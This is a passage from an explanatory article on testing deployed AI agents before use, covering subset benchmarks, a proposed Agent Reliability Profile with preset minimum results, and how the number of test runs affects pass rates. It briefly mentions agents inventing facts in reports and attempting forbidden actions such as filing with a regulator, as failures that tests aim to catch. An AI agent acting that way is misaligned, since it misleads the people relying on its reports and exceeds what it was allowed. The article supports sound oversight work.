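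She and Lin recommend choosing the subset again after any major change to the model, prompts or tools, and running the full benchmark periodically to check the subset's error. The method is in regular use, but they didn't test how often the subset would miss a drop in performance. Meta's analysts wrote the questions, so a close match with the full benchmark doesn't show that the score matches users' experience.

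### Minimum results set in advance

Even with a forecast, the company still has to decide whether a 40% failure rate is acceptable. In a September 2026 working draft sponsored by the non-profit MLCommons, Hsu and colleagues propose a way for banks and other financial firms to make such decisions. Their Agent Reliability Profile is a document that states how independently one deployed agent may act, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it.

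The Profile reports task success, consistency, robustness, rule compliance and other measures separately, with no combined score. Before running the tests, the firm sets the minimum results required to issue the Profile. Missing a safety minimum blocks the Profile, however good the average is. In the draft's example of an agent that reviews suspicious bank transactions, the minimums include no invented facts in its reports and no attempt to file a report with the regulator. The example Profile expires after a month, or sooner if the model, tools, controls or range of work changes materially.

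The draft also calls for more runs where results vary or errors would do more harm, but leaves open how many. Under a rule such as "no forbidden actions", an agent that attempts one in 1% of runs would pass a 100-run test 37% of the time, but a 300-run test only 5% of the time. A firm could therefore make the rule easier to pass by testing less, so it should set the number of runs when it sets the minimum.

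The Profile is still a proposal. Hsu and colleagues plan to first check whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words. They also leave open which of the Profile's measures best predict real incidents, so there is no evidence yet that an agent with a good Profile will fail less often.

Princeton University's reliability researchers also recommend that agents in general meet minimum levels of consistency and safety before deployment. The required level depends on whether a person reviews the work, and they consider a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures unacceptable for an agent that works alone. They want companies to report incidents and to repeat their tests regularly to catch declines in performance.

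The Princeton team has run the repeated and varied tests it recommends, but it has not published a trial of the deployment rules, so nobody knows which minimum levels would prevent costly failures. The company using the expense assistant would have to choose those levels based on its own costs. It might accept a 40% failure rate on receipt comparisons if checking a list takes two minutes, but still require approval before the agent changes supplier records.
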